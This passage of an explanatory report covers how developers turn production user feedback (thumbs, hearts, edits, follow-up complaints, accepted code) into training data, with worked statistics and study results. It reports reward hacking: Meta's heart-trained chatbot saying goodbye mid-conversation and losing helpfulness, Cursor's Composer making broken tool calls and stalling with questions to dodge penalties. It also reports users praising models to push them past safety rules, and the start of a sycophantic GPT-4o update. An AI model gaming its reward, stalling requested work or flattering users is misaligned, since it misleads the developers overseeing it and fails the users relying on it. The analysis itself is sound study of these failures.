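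Teams also tend to watch many metrics at once. The design tool's researchers tracked thumbs, requests for corrections and abandoned projects. A company that checks 20 unrelated metrics has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level, even if the new version changes none of them. The company should choose the main metric before the test begins.

### Only some users react

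Hearts are even rarer than thumbs, appearing on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. Han and colleagues found that users gave them mostly for companionship, recommendations and help with personal writing, and often at the end of a conversation. Messages that included the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

Uneven reactions like these can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, a company tries a plain style and a warm style on 10,000 answers each. The plain answers satisfy more users, but warmth makes satisfied users more likely to say thank you and dissatisfied users less likely to complain. The warm style could therefore get more thanks and fewer complaints, even though it satisfies fewer users.

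| | Plain style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-up | 1% | 4% |
| Thumbs-ups | 80 | 240 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-down | 5% | 2% |
| Thumbs-downs | 100 | 80 |
| Positive share of all clicks | 44% | 75% |

The warm style satisfies 60% of users and the plain style satisfies 80%, but the warm style has a higher thumbs-up rate (2.4% against 0.8%) and gets fewer thumbs-downs. An A/B test would not reveal the problem, because the gap in thumbs-up rates is statistically significant, with a z of about 9, and collecting ten times as many answers would make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

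The company could correct the figures if it knew the click rates, since 80 thumbs-ups at a rate of 1% imply 8,000 satisfied users. But the log doesn't contain those rates. The plain style would get the same 80 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs if only half the users were satisfied, 1.6% of them clicked up, and 2% of the others clicked down.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) analyzes this problem formally. The goal is to estimate the share of all interactions that are satisfactory, but the average of the clicks estimates the share among interactions that received a click. The two shares are equal only if clicking is unrelated to satisfaction.

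Part of the bias arises because users click more often in some topics than in others, and this part is fairly easy to remove. Suppose 90% of conversations are about recipes and 10% about code, but each topic supplies half the clicks. If 90% of recipe clicks and 50% of code clicks are positive, the plain average is 70%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 86%. This works if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic are equally likely to click. They aren't in the example of plain and warm answers, so weighting by topic wouldn't help there.

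Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating the clicks. The plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong they made the bias. Methods that started with almost no assumptions about click rates still missed by 22 to 33 points. A method that started with rough estimates of how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber them came within 4 to 13 points. They say a company can get both estimates from its own logs. That seems optimistic, because the number of thumbs-downs depends on how many users are dissatisfied as well as on how readily they click.

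A safer remedy is to ask users about a random sample of answers. If the company asked about 500 answers in each style and everyone replied, it would almost certainly find that the plain style was better. In practice some people wouldn't reply, but asking selected users a short question is much more likely to get representative responses than offering a button that hardly anyone uses.

The mix of clicks also depends on what people use the product for. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed considerably between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The mix can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* points out that as a model improves, users have fewer plain failures to report, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback even if they haven't become more common. The study used thumbs data to examine trends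 because Anthropic keeps those conversations longer than ordinary ones. At a company with similar retention rules, the data that goes back furthest comes from users who chose to click.

### A click without a comparison

In the savings example, the user never saw the answer that advised against the purchase, so their thumbs-up can't show which of the two they would have preferred. A click also doesn't show whether the user was reacting to the answer or to the situation they asked about. Someone who learns that their visa has expired may click thumbs-down on an accurate explanation.

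It can also be hard to tell which answer a reaction is about. Nie and colleagues found that users often ignored a clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, even though the question may have made that answer possible. They also found that users tended to give feedback at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common. In the data behind *Who's in Charge?*, a rating applied to the whole conversation.

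Other causes have nothing to do with the text. A user may be in a bad mood, annoyed by a price rise, or pleased that the answer came quickly. When Meta let its characters generate images on request, a measure of how widely people engaged with them rose by 1.7% in a seven-day A/B test. A user survey described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically detectable difference in satisfaction between the top three consumer chat platforms. It suggests that once models are good enough, the interface, price, style and content rules may matter more to users than small gains in ability.

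An A/B test balances users' moods and prices between versions, but it can't separate the effects of changes made together. If a new model is more accurate but takes five seconds longer to answer, users may click at the same rate as before, and the team may wrongly conclude that users don't care about accuracy. The team can isolate the effect of the text by delaying the old model's answers by five seconds.

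### Private standards and later effects

A rater can look up whether a warning counts as helpful or as a lecture, while a user applies their own standard, which may change from day to day.

Liu, Zhang and Choi found that what praise means can depend on who is using the product. They compared prompts from WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, with prompts from LMSYS, a site where people test and compare models. In WildChat, the prompts whose answers drew praise were of higher quality than average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good work on clear, demanding requests. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of the lowest quality. Many came from users who praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. In both datasets, prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. A developer who treated all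 praise as a sign of a good answer would sometimes reward the model for doing things the developer's own rating instructions forbid.

Users also judge responses by different standards depending on what they know. A parent may give a thumbs-up to confident but outdated advice about a fever that a doctor may give a thumbs-down, and the log would show both ratings with equal weight.

Even a user with good judgment can only react to what has happened so far. Someone who puts their savings into one stock may be delighted for a year before the price falls. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned and said things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with this kind of outcome had a much lower share of thumbs-ups than average. But the researchers could detect regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation. If someone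 regretted the message a week later, or told only a friend, any thumbs-up they had given would stay in the data.

Return visits cover a longer period but are hard to interpret. Han and colleagues looked at whether new Meta AI users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 32% stay. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who give hearts may have been more enthusiastic from the start.

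People may also keep using a product that does them little good. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants with all the language-model features used it on more days than those with the basic version. The researchers did not take this as evidence of a consistent benefit, because they had promoted one of the features to that group, other measures of use showed no significant difference, and use declined in every group.

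Longer experiments would help, but companies rarely run them. According to *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), they often can't keep a control group on an old model long enough to see the outcomes that matter most. Once everyone has moved to the new model, analysts can only compare user behavior before and after the switch, and anything else that changed in the meantime could explain a difference.

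### What logs show that labels miss

Preference labels lack some information that more careful rating can't supply. Raters usually judge answers to requests they didn't write, so they have to guess what the user wanted. In an experiment described in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models rewrote unsatisfactory answers with and without the user's feedback. The rewrites based on feedback fixed the user's problem more often, but in most settings another language model preferred the rewrites made without it. Human raters might judge better than this model did, but they would also lack the user's knowledge of what was wrong.

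Behaviour can show preferences that are hard to predict from the text. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, asked crowd workers to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics and recorded their mouse movements and, by webcam, where they looked. From the text alone, reward models predicted which of two answers a person preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding features from the mouse and gaze recordings raised accuracy to 64%, which is still far from reliable, partly because people read so differently. Some read steadily to the end of an answer, others went back over what they had read, and a few barely read it. The participants were paid and knew they were being recorded, so ordinary users may behave differently.

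Logged reactions sometimes agree with annotators' judgments. In a small study, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether users would continue a chat or give a thumbs-up. These models ranked successive versions of a chatbot much as a reward model trained on annotators' choices did. But the annotators had been choosing the more engaging answer, so the agreement shows that the logged reactions tracked engagement rather than accuracy.

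Logs are also the only practical way to observe long-term use. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by the quarter they signed up and found that active users in every group came to send more messages per day. They attribute the increase both to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses for them. A rater who sees one exchange can't observe either change. Live tests can also expose weaknesses in a developer's other evaluations. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* describes a common problem in which a new model passes every offline test but brings no improvement when real users try it.

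Analytics may be most useful for showing which users the raters fail to represent. Most of the people who judged general tasks for HelpSteer3 lived in three English-speaking countries. ChatGPT, by contrast, has recently grown faster in low- and middle-income countries. Among its users who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages. Tamkin and colleagues found that people writing to Claude in Japanese or Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly. A developer could use findings like these to decide which prompts to collect and which raters to hire.

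Analysts have to look for such groups because they can be lost in averages. *Affective Use and Emotional Wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the MIT Media Lab's account of research with OpenAI, reports that even among the heaviest users, highly emotional use was concentrated in a small share. It warns that the effects of this use may not show up in platform-wide figures. An A/B test could therefore favour a version that pleases most people slightly but seriously harms a few.

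Analytics also leaves out everyone who doesn't use the product, including people affected by its answers. A landlord may receive a threatening letter that a tenant wrote with a chatbot, but only the tenant can rate the chatbot's answer. Even users can use a thumbs button only to rate an answer. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that companies should instead discuss with different groups of the public what language models are for and where to use them, questions that clicks and preference labels can't settle.

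## Turning production signals into training data

A chat log contains prompts, answers and reactions, but training also needs a second answer for comparison, a good or bad label, or a numerical reward. Thumbs ratings need the least conversion because KTO can train on single answers labeled good or bad. For most other signals, the developer has to create the missing answer, label or reward, which requires guessing what users meant.

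| Signal | What the developer makes from it | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and retries | A preference pair, with the old text rejected | Writing and coding tools, where users repair the output | The user changed something the model couldn't have known |
| Follow-up messages | A corrected answer, or a correction to individual words | Chat products with long conversations | One person's wish becomes everyone's default |
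| Rare reactions, such as hearts | A model that predicts the reaction to any answer | Products with enough traffic to collect many thousands of reactions | The model learns tricks that earn the reaction |
| Accepting, keeping or deleting output | A reward for each thing the model does | Products where users act within minutes and updates are quick | Gaps in the rules for calculating the reward |

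### Pairs from edits and retries

When a user edits a draft, the developer gets the original and a version the user liked better. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use this pair. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the edited text as chosen and the draft as rejected, or count the changes and use reinforcement learning to reduce that count.

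Suppose the model drafts an email, and the user makes the greeting more formal but leaves a clumsy third paragraph alone. Training the model to imitate the edited email teaches it both the new greeting and the clumsy paragraph. In a preference pair of the edited email and the original draft, the clumsy paragraph appears in both versions and roughly cancels out, so training concentrates on the greeting. Counting the changes shows that the draft needed little work, but not where. Counts also cover unedited drafts, which can't form a pair, but a count of zero can also mean that the user gave up on the draft.

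A model writes both answers in an ordinary preference pair, but the user writes one of them in a pair made from an edit, so the usual theory needs an extra assumption. Misra and colleagues assume that, for any two texts A and B, the ratio of how often users would edit A into B to how often they would edit B into A equals the ratio of how often an ideal model would write B to how often it would write A. If users turn A into B 30% of the time and B into A 10% of the time, the ideal model writes B three times as often as A. If the current model drafts both equally often, B is the chosen text in three-quarters of the logged pairs of A and B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probability when B's score is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than A's. The assumption fails when an edit adds information only the user has. If a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because a meeting has moved, training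 on that edit only makes the model favor "Thursday".

Because none of the three uses is best in every situation, the researchers train a model with each, plus a fourth that combines imitation with preference pairs, and choose among them during live use. Each new request goes to the model with the lowest value of:

average edit cost − α × √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of requests so far, n is the number that this model has handled, and α controls how much to explore. The subtracted term is large for a model with few trials, so a model whose early results were poor by chance is tried again. In two test domains, this method did better than using edits in only one way, but the users were simulated.

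Small, targeted edits may be especially informative. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) turned feedback on highlighted passages into step-by-step revisions. Pairs made from single revisions trained a Llama model better than ordinary comparisons between two answers. Using every step also produced 1,303 pairs, compared with 277 for the other methods. The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the edit-trained models had extra fine-tuning on finished revisions. The feedback also came from annotators, who may edit more carefully than users in a hurry.

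A retry is weaker evidence than an edit, because the user may only want a second idea. It yields a usable pair when the user complains about one answer and is then satisfied with its replacement, which rarely happens. WildFeedback is a dataset of 88,920 WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 labelled users' satisfaction. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12% of these conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. Only 491, or 0.55%, contained a revised answer that satisfied a previously dissatisfied user.

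DRIFT, the method in that paper, takes only the rejected answer in each pair from users. The current model writes the chosen answer from a prompt that includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new chosen answers to the same prompts, and the process repeats. Two rounds on about 11,000 complaints raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7.

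The researchers also tried the reverse, using answers that had satisfied users as the chosen half of each pair and the model's own answers as the rejected half. The score fell to 37.9. The satisfying answers came from older ChatGPT models, and the Qwen model could probably often do better. An answer that was good enough to satisfy a user at the time isn't necessarily better than what a newer model would write.

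With DRIFT, the Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but after a correction for length it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Before the main training, the researchers warmed up the model on the 491 natural pairs, for which the log supplied both halves. This warm-up alone raised the corrected win rate to 42.1%, which accounts for about four-fifths of the length-corrected gain. But on WildBench, the warm-up added only half a point.

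### What follow-up messages can teach

Complaints in conversation are far more common than edits or clicks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% were new requests, 27% were renewed attempts with feedback on the answer, 5% repeated the request without feedback, and just over 1% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback. These averaged 272 characters, so users usually wrote more than just that the answer was wrong.

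Training on them has produced mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi took 20,000 requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o mini write better answers, with or without seeing the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen requests. They also tried KTO on the original answers, using praise and complaints as marks. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on the longer and harder requests in WildBench. These are the scores for models trained on WildChat conversations:

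| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked by praise or complaint (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
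| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints helped the models on short questions but hurt them on hard ones. On WildBench, both models did better when they were trained to imitate GPT-4o mini's answers to random requests, without any user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

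*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, argues that users' feedback is useful and that it has seemed too noisy because of how researchers measure improvement. The paper compares revisions made with and without feedback, including revisions of 1,000 unsatisfactory answers from real conversations. An AI judge checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Feedback raised the share that did from 70% to 89% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

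A second AI judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and so should have won, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Revisions made without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and the judge seems to have favoured stylistic changes. This could explain an earlier result of Liu, Zhang and Choi, in which a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% when it couldn't.

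The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. The automated judge that checked for fixes was given the complaint, so it measured whether a revision responded to that complaint. A revision can do that and still make something else worse. Annotators checked 63 of the real cases and agreed only weakly with the judge (kappa = 0.24).

The paper's artificial data gives firmer evidence. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Human agreement on these cases was much higher, with a kappa of 0.81. Telling the models how to fix the error raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%. Even telling them only that the answer was wrong added 3 to 10 percentage points. This suggests that a thumbs-down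 could help with revision too, although every criticised answer in this test really was faulty.

The two papers also address different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model can use a complaint to fix the answer that prompted it. They didn't train any model, but they expect the benefit to carry over to training. In training, though, the model has to learn from one user's complaint how to give other users a better first answer. Their own example shows why this is difficult. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right revision, but a model trained to give it in reply to the original request would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. When the researchers used a model to classify real feedback, it labeled only 48% as applicable to all users who asked the same question.

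### Separating corrections from personal wishes

Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model on preference pairs made from users' follow-up messages. The model rewrote each criticised answer using the user's feedback, and the rewrite became the chosen answer. Each pair included a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from their other conversations. The researchers tested the model on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 judged whether the model's answers were better than ChatGPT's original ones.

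| How the researchers made the chosen answers | Wins on WildChat users' requests | Length-corrected wins on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch, without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the answers, even without the users' feedback. The feedback added nearly 6 points on the WildChat requests, where the judge considered each user's tastes, but only half a point on AlpacaEval, which isn't tailored to a particular user. As in the pasta example, much of what people say in follow-up messages is about themselves, so it helps personalisation more than a model's general ability.

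Quality filtering made an even bigger difference. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, and also removed low-quality examples. The win rate on users' requests rose by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 without them. The method therefore still depends on preference judgments, which are needed to train the reward model. Variety among users also helped, as data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from ten.

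For requests without follow-up, the team had the model write 64 answers and used a reward model given the user's preferences to pick the best and worst. This raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 77.9%. But a reward model without user information got 77.0%, so nearly all of that gain came from the general reward model. On a test of personal fit, the win rate was 61.0% with user information and 52.7% without it.

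Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort the contents of each message before training. They check whether every good answer to the original request would have to meet the user's demand. Suppose someone asks how to buy shares and replies, "That broker closed last year, and could you put it in a table? Also, what's the capital of Peru?" Any good answer must name a working broker, so that part is a correction, and it changes the model's default behaviour. A good answer doesn't need a table, so that part is a refinement, and it trains a separate add-on that learns when such refinements are likely to be welcome. The question about Peru isn't used for training. A language model does the sorting, and if it mistakes a refinement for a correction, one user's taste changes the default behaviour for everyone.

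Another method skips the rewriting. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer:

signal = log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose this follow-up raises the probability of "YES" from 70% to 90%, a signal of +0.25, and lowers the probability of continuing with "water" from 60% to 10%, a signal of −1.79. Training then makes "YES" slightly more likely and "water" much less likely. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES". If the user had instead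 changed the subject by asking for 27 × 4, the probabilities would have barely moved, and training would have had almost no effect.

The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, also on 14,000 random ones:

| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
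| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge questions | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them disappear without selection. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at hard requests. Training it to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, again because many of those answers came from older models and had annoyed users. The method requires a model that interprets complaints correctly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to get the model to break its safety rules.

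### Meta's prediction of heart reactions

All these methods require the user to say or change something. When the only signal is a rare click, a developer can train a model to predict it. Han and colleagues did this at Meta with Love reactions, the hearts that users leave on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They looked for a signal that was common enough to collect, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with users coming back. Hearts correlated more strongly with return visits than thumbs did.

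The predictor is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and the latest answer as input, and outputs the probability of a heart. The training data contained a million answers, of which 100,000 had hearts. The natural rate would have given only about 1,000, so the researchers oversampled answers with hearts, which makes the predicted probabilities too high. If the answers without hearts were a random sample, a score of 10% corresponds to the true average of 0.1%, and a score of 50% to roughly 0.9%. This doesn't affect the ranking of answers. A more serious problem is that every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users who don't click have no complaint. The predictor therefore learns when people tend to give hearts as well as which answers deserve them.

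It worked well as a forecasting tool. The researchers calculated its average score for ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with changes in the live heart rate. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate, before any user saw a new version, how many hearts it would attract. But nobody had trained those ten versions to attract hearts. Training a chatbot to raise the score risks over-optimization, and the correlation may then no longer hold.

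The team then used the predictor as a reward, alongside a helpfulness model and a safety model. The three chatbot versions in Meta's A/B test were 70-billion-parameter Llama models that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
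| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Relative change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 0.10% to 0.128% of messages, or 280 extra hearts per million answers. The lower helpfulness score, by contrast, is an average over all the answers in the evaluation, including those that would never have received a heart. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is generous given the 16% loss in helpfulness and the lower safety scores in both heart-trained versions.

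The rise in "bye" is reward hacking in a live product. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart, and the aggressive version began saying goodbye mid-conversation. It answered one user's gibberish with a farewell, and said goodbye again on each of the next few turns. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, because questions keep a conversation going.

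Saying "bye" didn't earn many hearts. The aggressive version said it in about 21,000 more answers per million. If those answers were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts, less than a tenth of the increase. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

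The predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Using a safety classifier to remove these cases from the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. To stop the goodbyes, they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. With a weighted sum, a model can make up for a less helpful answer by being charming, and a minimum helpfulness score would prevent that.

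### Cursor's rewards for accepted and lasting code

A developer can skip the predictor if data on users' behaviour arrives quickly enough to serve as the reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with two models. One, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change as they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept.

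Unwanted suggestions interrupt people, so the model needs to learn when to stay silent. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how a reward can teach this. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

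0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15 on average, so the model should show nothing. To set any other threshold t, the reward is 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The model never has to state the probability, because training on these rewards favours the behaviour that a correct estimate would produce. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

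A separate filter can hide unpromising suggestions. GitHub's Copilot appears to have used one in 2022, a simple statistical model that scored suggestions using 11 features and blocked any below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the model that writes the suggestions rather than add a filter, since that model already has a detailed representation of the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

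This kind of reinforcement learning needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch what users do with it. This process takes one and a half to two hours.

The company's other model, Composer, takes on larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can copy a computer fairly well, but it is much harder to copy the person giving the instructions, and that is Cursor's reason for learning from real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

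1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Software converts their responses into rewards.
3. The team updates the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If it passes, it replaces the old version, and the cycle starts again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Lasting edits are a better sign of quality than accepted suggestions, since people sometimes accept code and delete it a minute later. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is harder to interpret, because users may have been happier with the speed. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's unclear how much of these small differences could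 be due to chance.

Training Cursor's Composer model produced two reward hacks. In one, Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made a broken tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a difficult task. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because the example never reaches the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

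In the other hack, the model asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so bad code lowered the reward and a question didn't. The share of responses with edits fell sharply, which the team at Cursor noticed through monitoring. They couldn't penalise every question, because some are useful, so they changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable.

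Both hacks worked because the model got zero reward, not a penalty, for doing nothing. In Tab, zero reward for showing no suggestion is intentional, because the programmer just carries on typing. But Composer's users have asked for work and are waiting for it. Before training on user behaviour, a developer should therefore work out what reward the model gets for refusing, stalling, asking a question or crashing, and whether users would agree with that value.

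Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done notice when a model isn't helping. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't. But Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that had learned to say goodbye too early. And Cursor found the drop in editing by watching its own statistics, since the reward had not corrected the problem.

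Users currently respond to Composer's suggested edits within about an hour. Cursor expects feedback to come later and less often as models work alone for longer, but it will apply to a finished job, which is easier to judge than a single edit. Collecting data for each update will also take longer, so a fault in the reward could stay in use longer before anyone sees its effects.

### When repeated learning decays

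A model that learns from users every day also learns from the results of its earlier mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested the effects of this over weeks and months. A small Qwen model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer wants. Kongsilp ran 127 of these trials, some lasting a simulated year, with different judges.

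When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work with the help of the user's comments, its score rose for about six days and then fell. By the end of the year it averaged 5, lower than before training.

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to score attempts as successes or failures based on users' reactions. The first version worked with blunt users, but the second failed when Kongsilp tested it on more polite ones. It gave its top score when a simulated shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. In three of five trials, the model being trained on these scores stopped buying after the first night. It had only a handful of examples to learn from, and one to three of them were failures like this. Nearly all it had learned was whether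 to complete a purchase, so a few bad examples were enough to change its behavior.

A revised reader used a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result. The share of polite complaints and farewells that it mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five trials then stayed close to the score achieved with true outcomes, but by day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22. Their training examples were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 from the judge that had access to the outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of examples caused the decline, since some earlier trials had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

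Across 97 of the two-week trials, models with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 trials that used a reader, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less.

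Reading users' replies carefully didn't help when users couldn't see the result. In a second benchmark, the model handled customer-service requests by changing records in a database that customers couldn't see, so they sincerely thanked it after it had booked the wrong thing or broken a rule. The reader understood them correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. In 30 days, the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropped from solving 23% of the test tasks to solving 4%.

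That model's score fell to 13% even when it was trained only on true successes. About three-quarters of those successes were in airline tasks, which were easier for it, and it improved at those while getting worse at retail and telecoms tasks. Successes collected in production also tend to overrepresent the kinds of request a model handles best, so a developer should balance the topics before each update.

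The experiments used very small models and simulated users, and larger models may do better. The experiments also had no equivalent of Cursor's tests before release, so each night's model was deployed the next morning however badly it had performed. Such tests would have caught the collapses on the first day, but they would not have shown which of the answers users had given thanks for were wrong. To find those, a developer needs a record of the outcome, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking.

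## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

Kongsilp's simulated customers approved of bad work because they couldn't see the mistakes. But a user can also read every word of an answer, like it, and end up worse off for following it. Someone told that quitting their job is a brave idea may click thumbs-up months before finding out whether it was a good one. If the developer uses that click as a reward, the model learns to give more answers like the one the user approved. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

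### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines the promising ones in a single model. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

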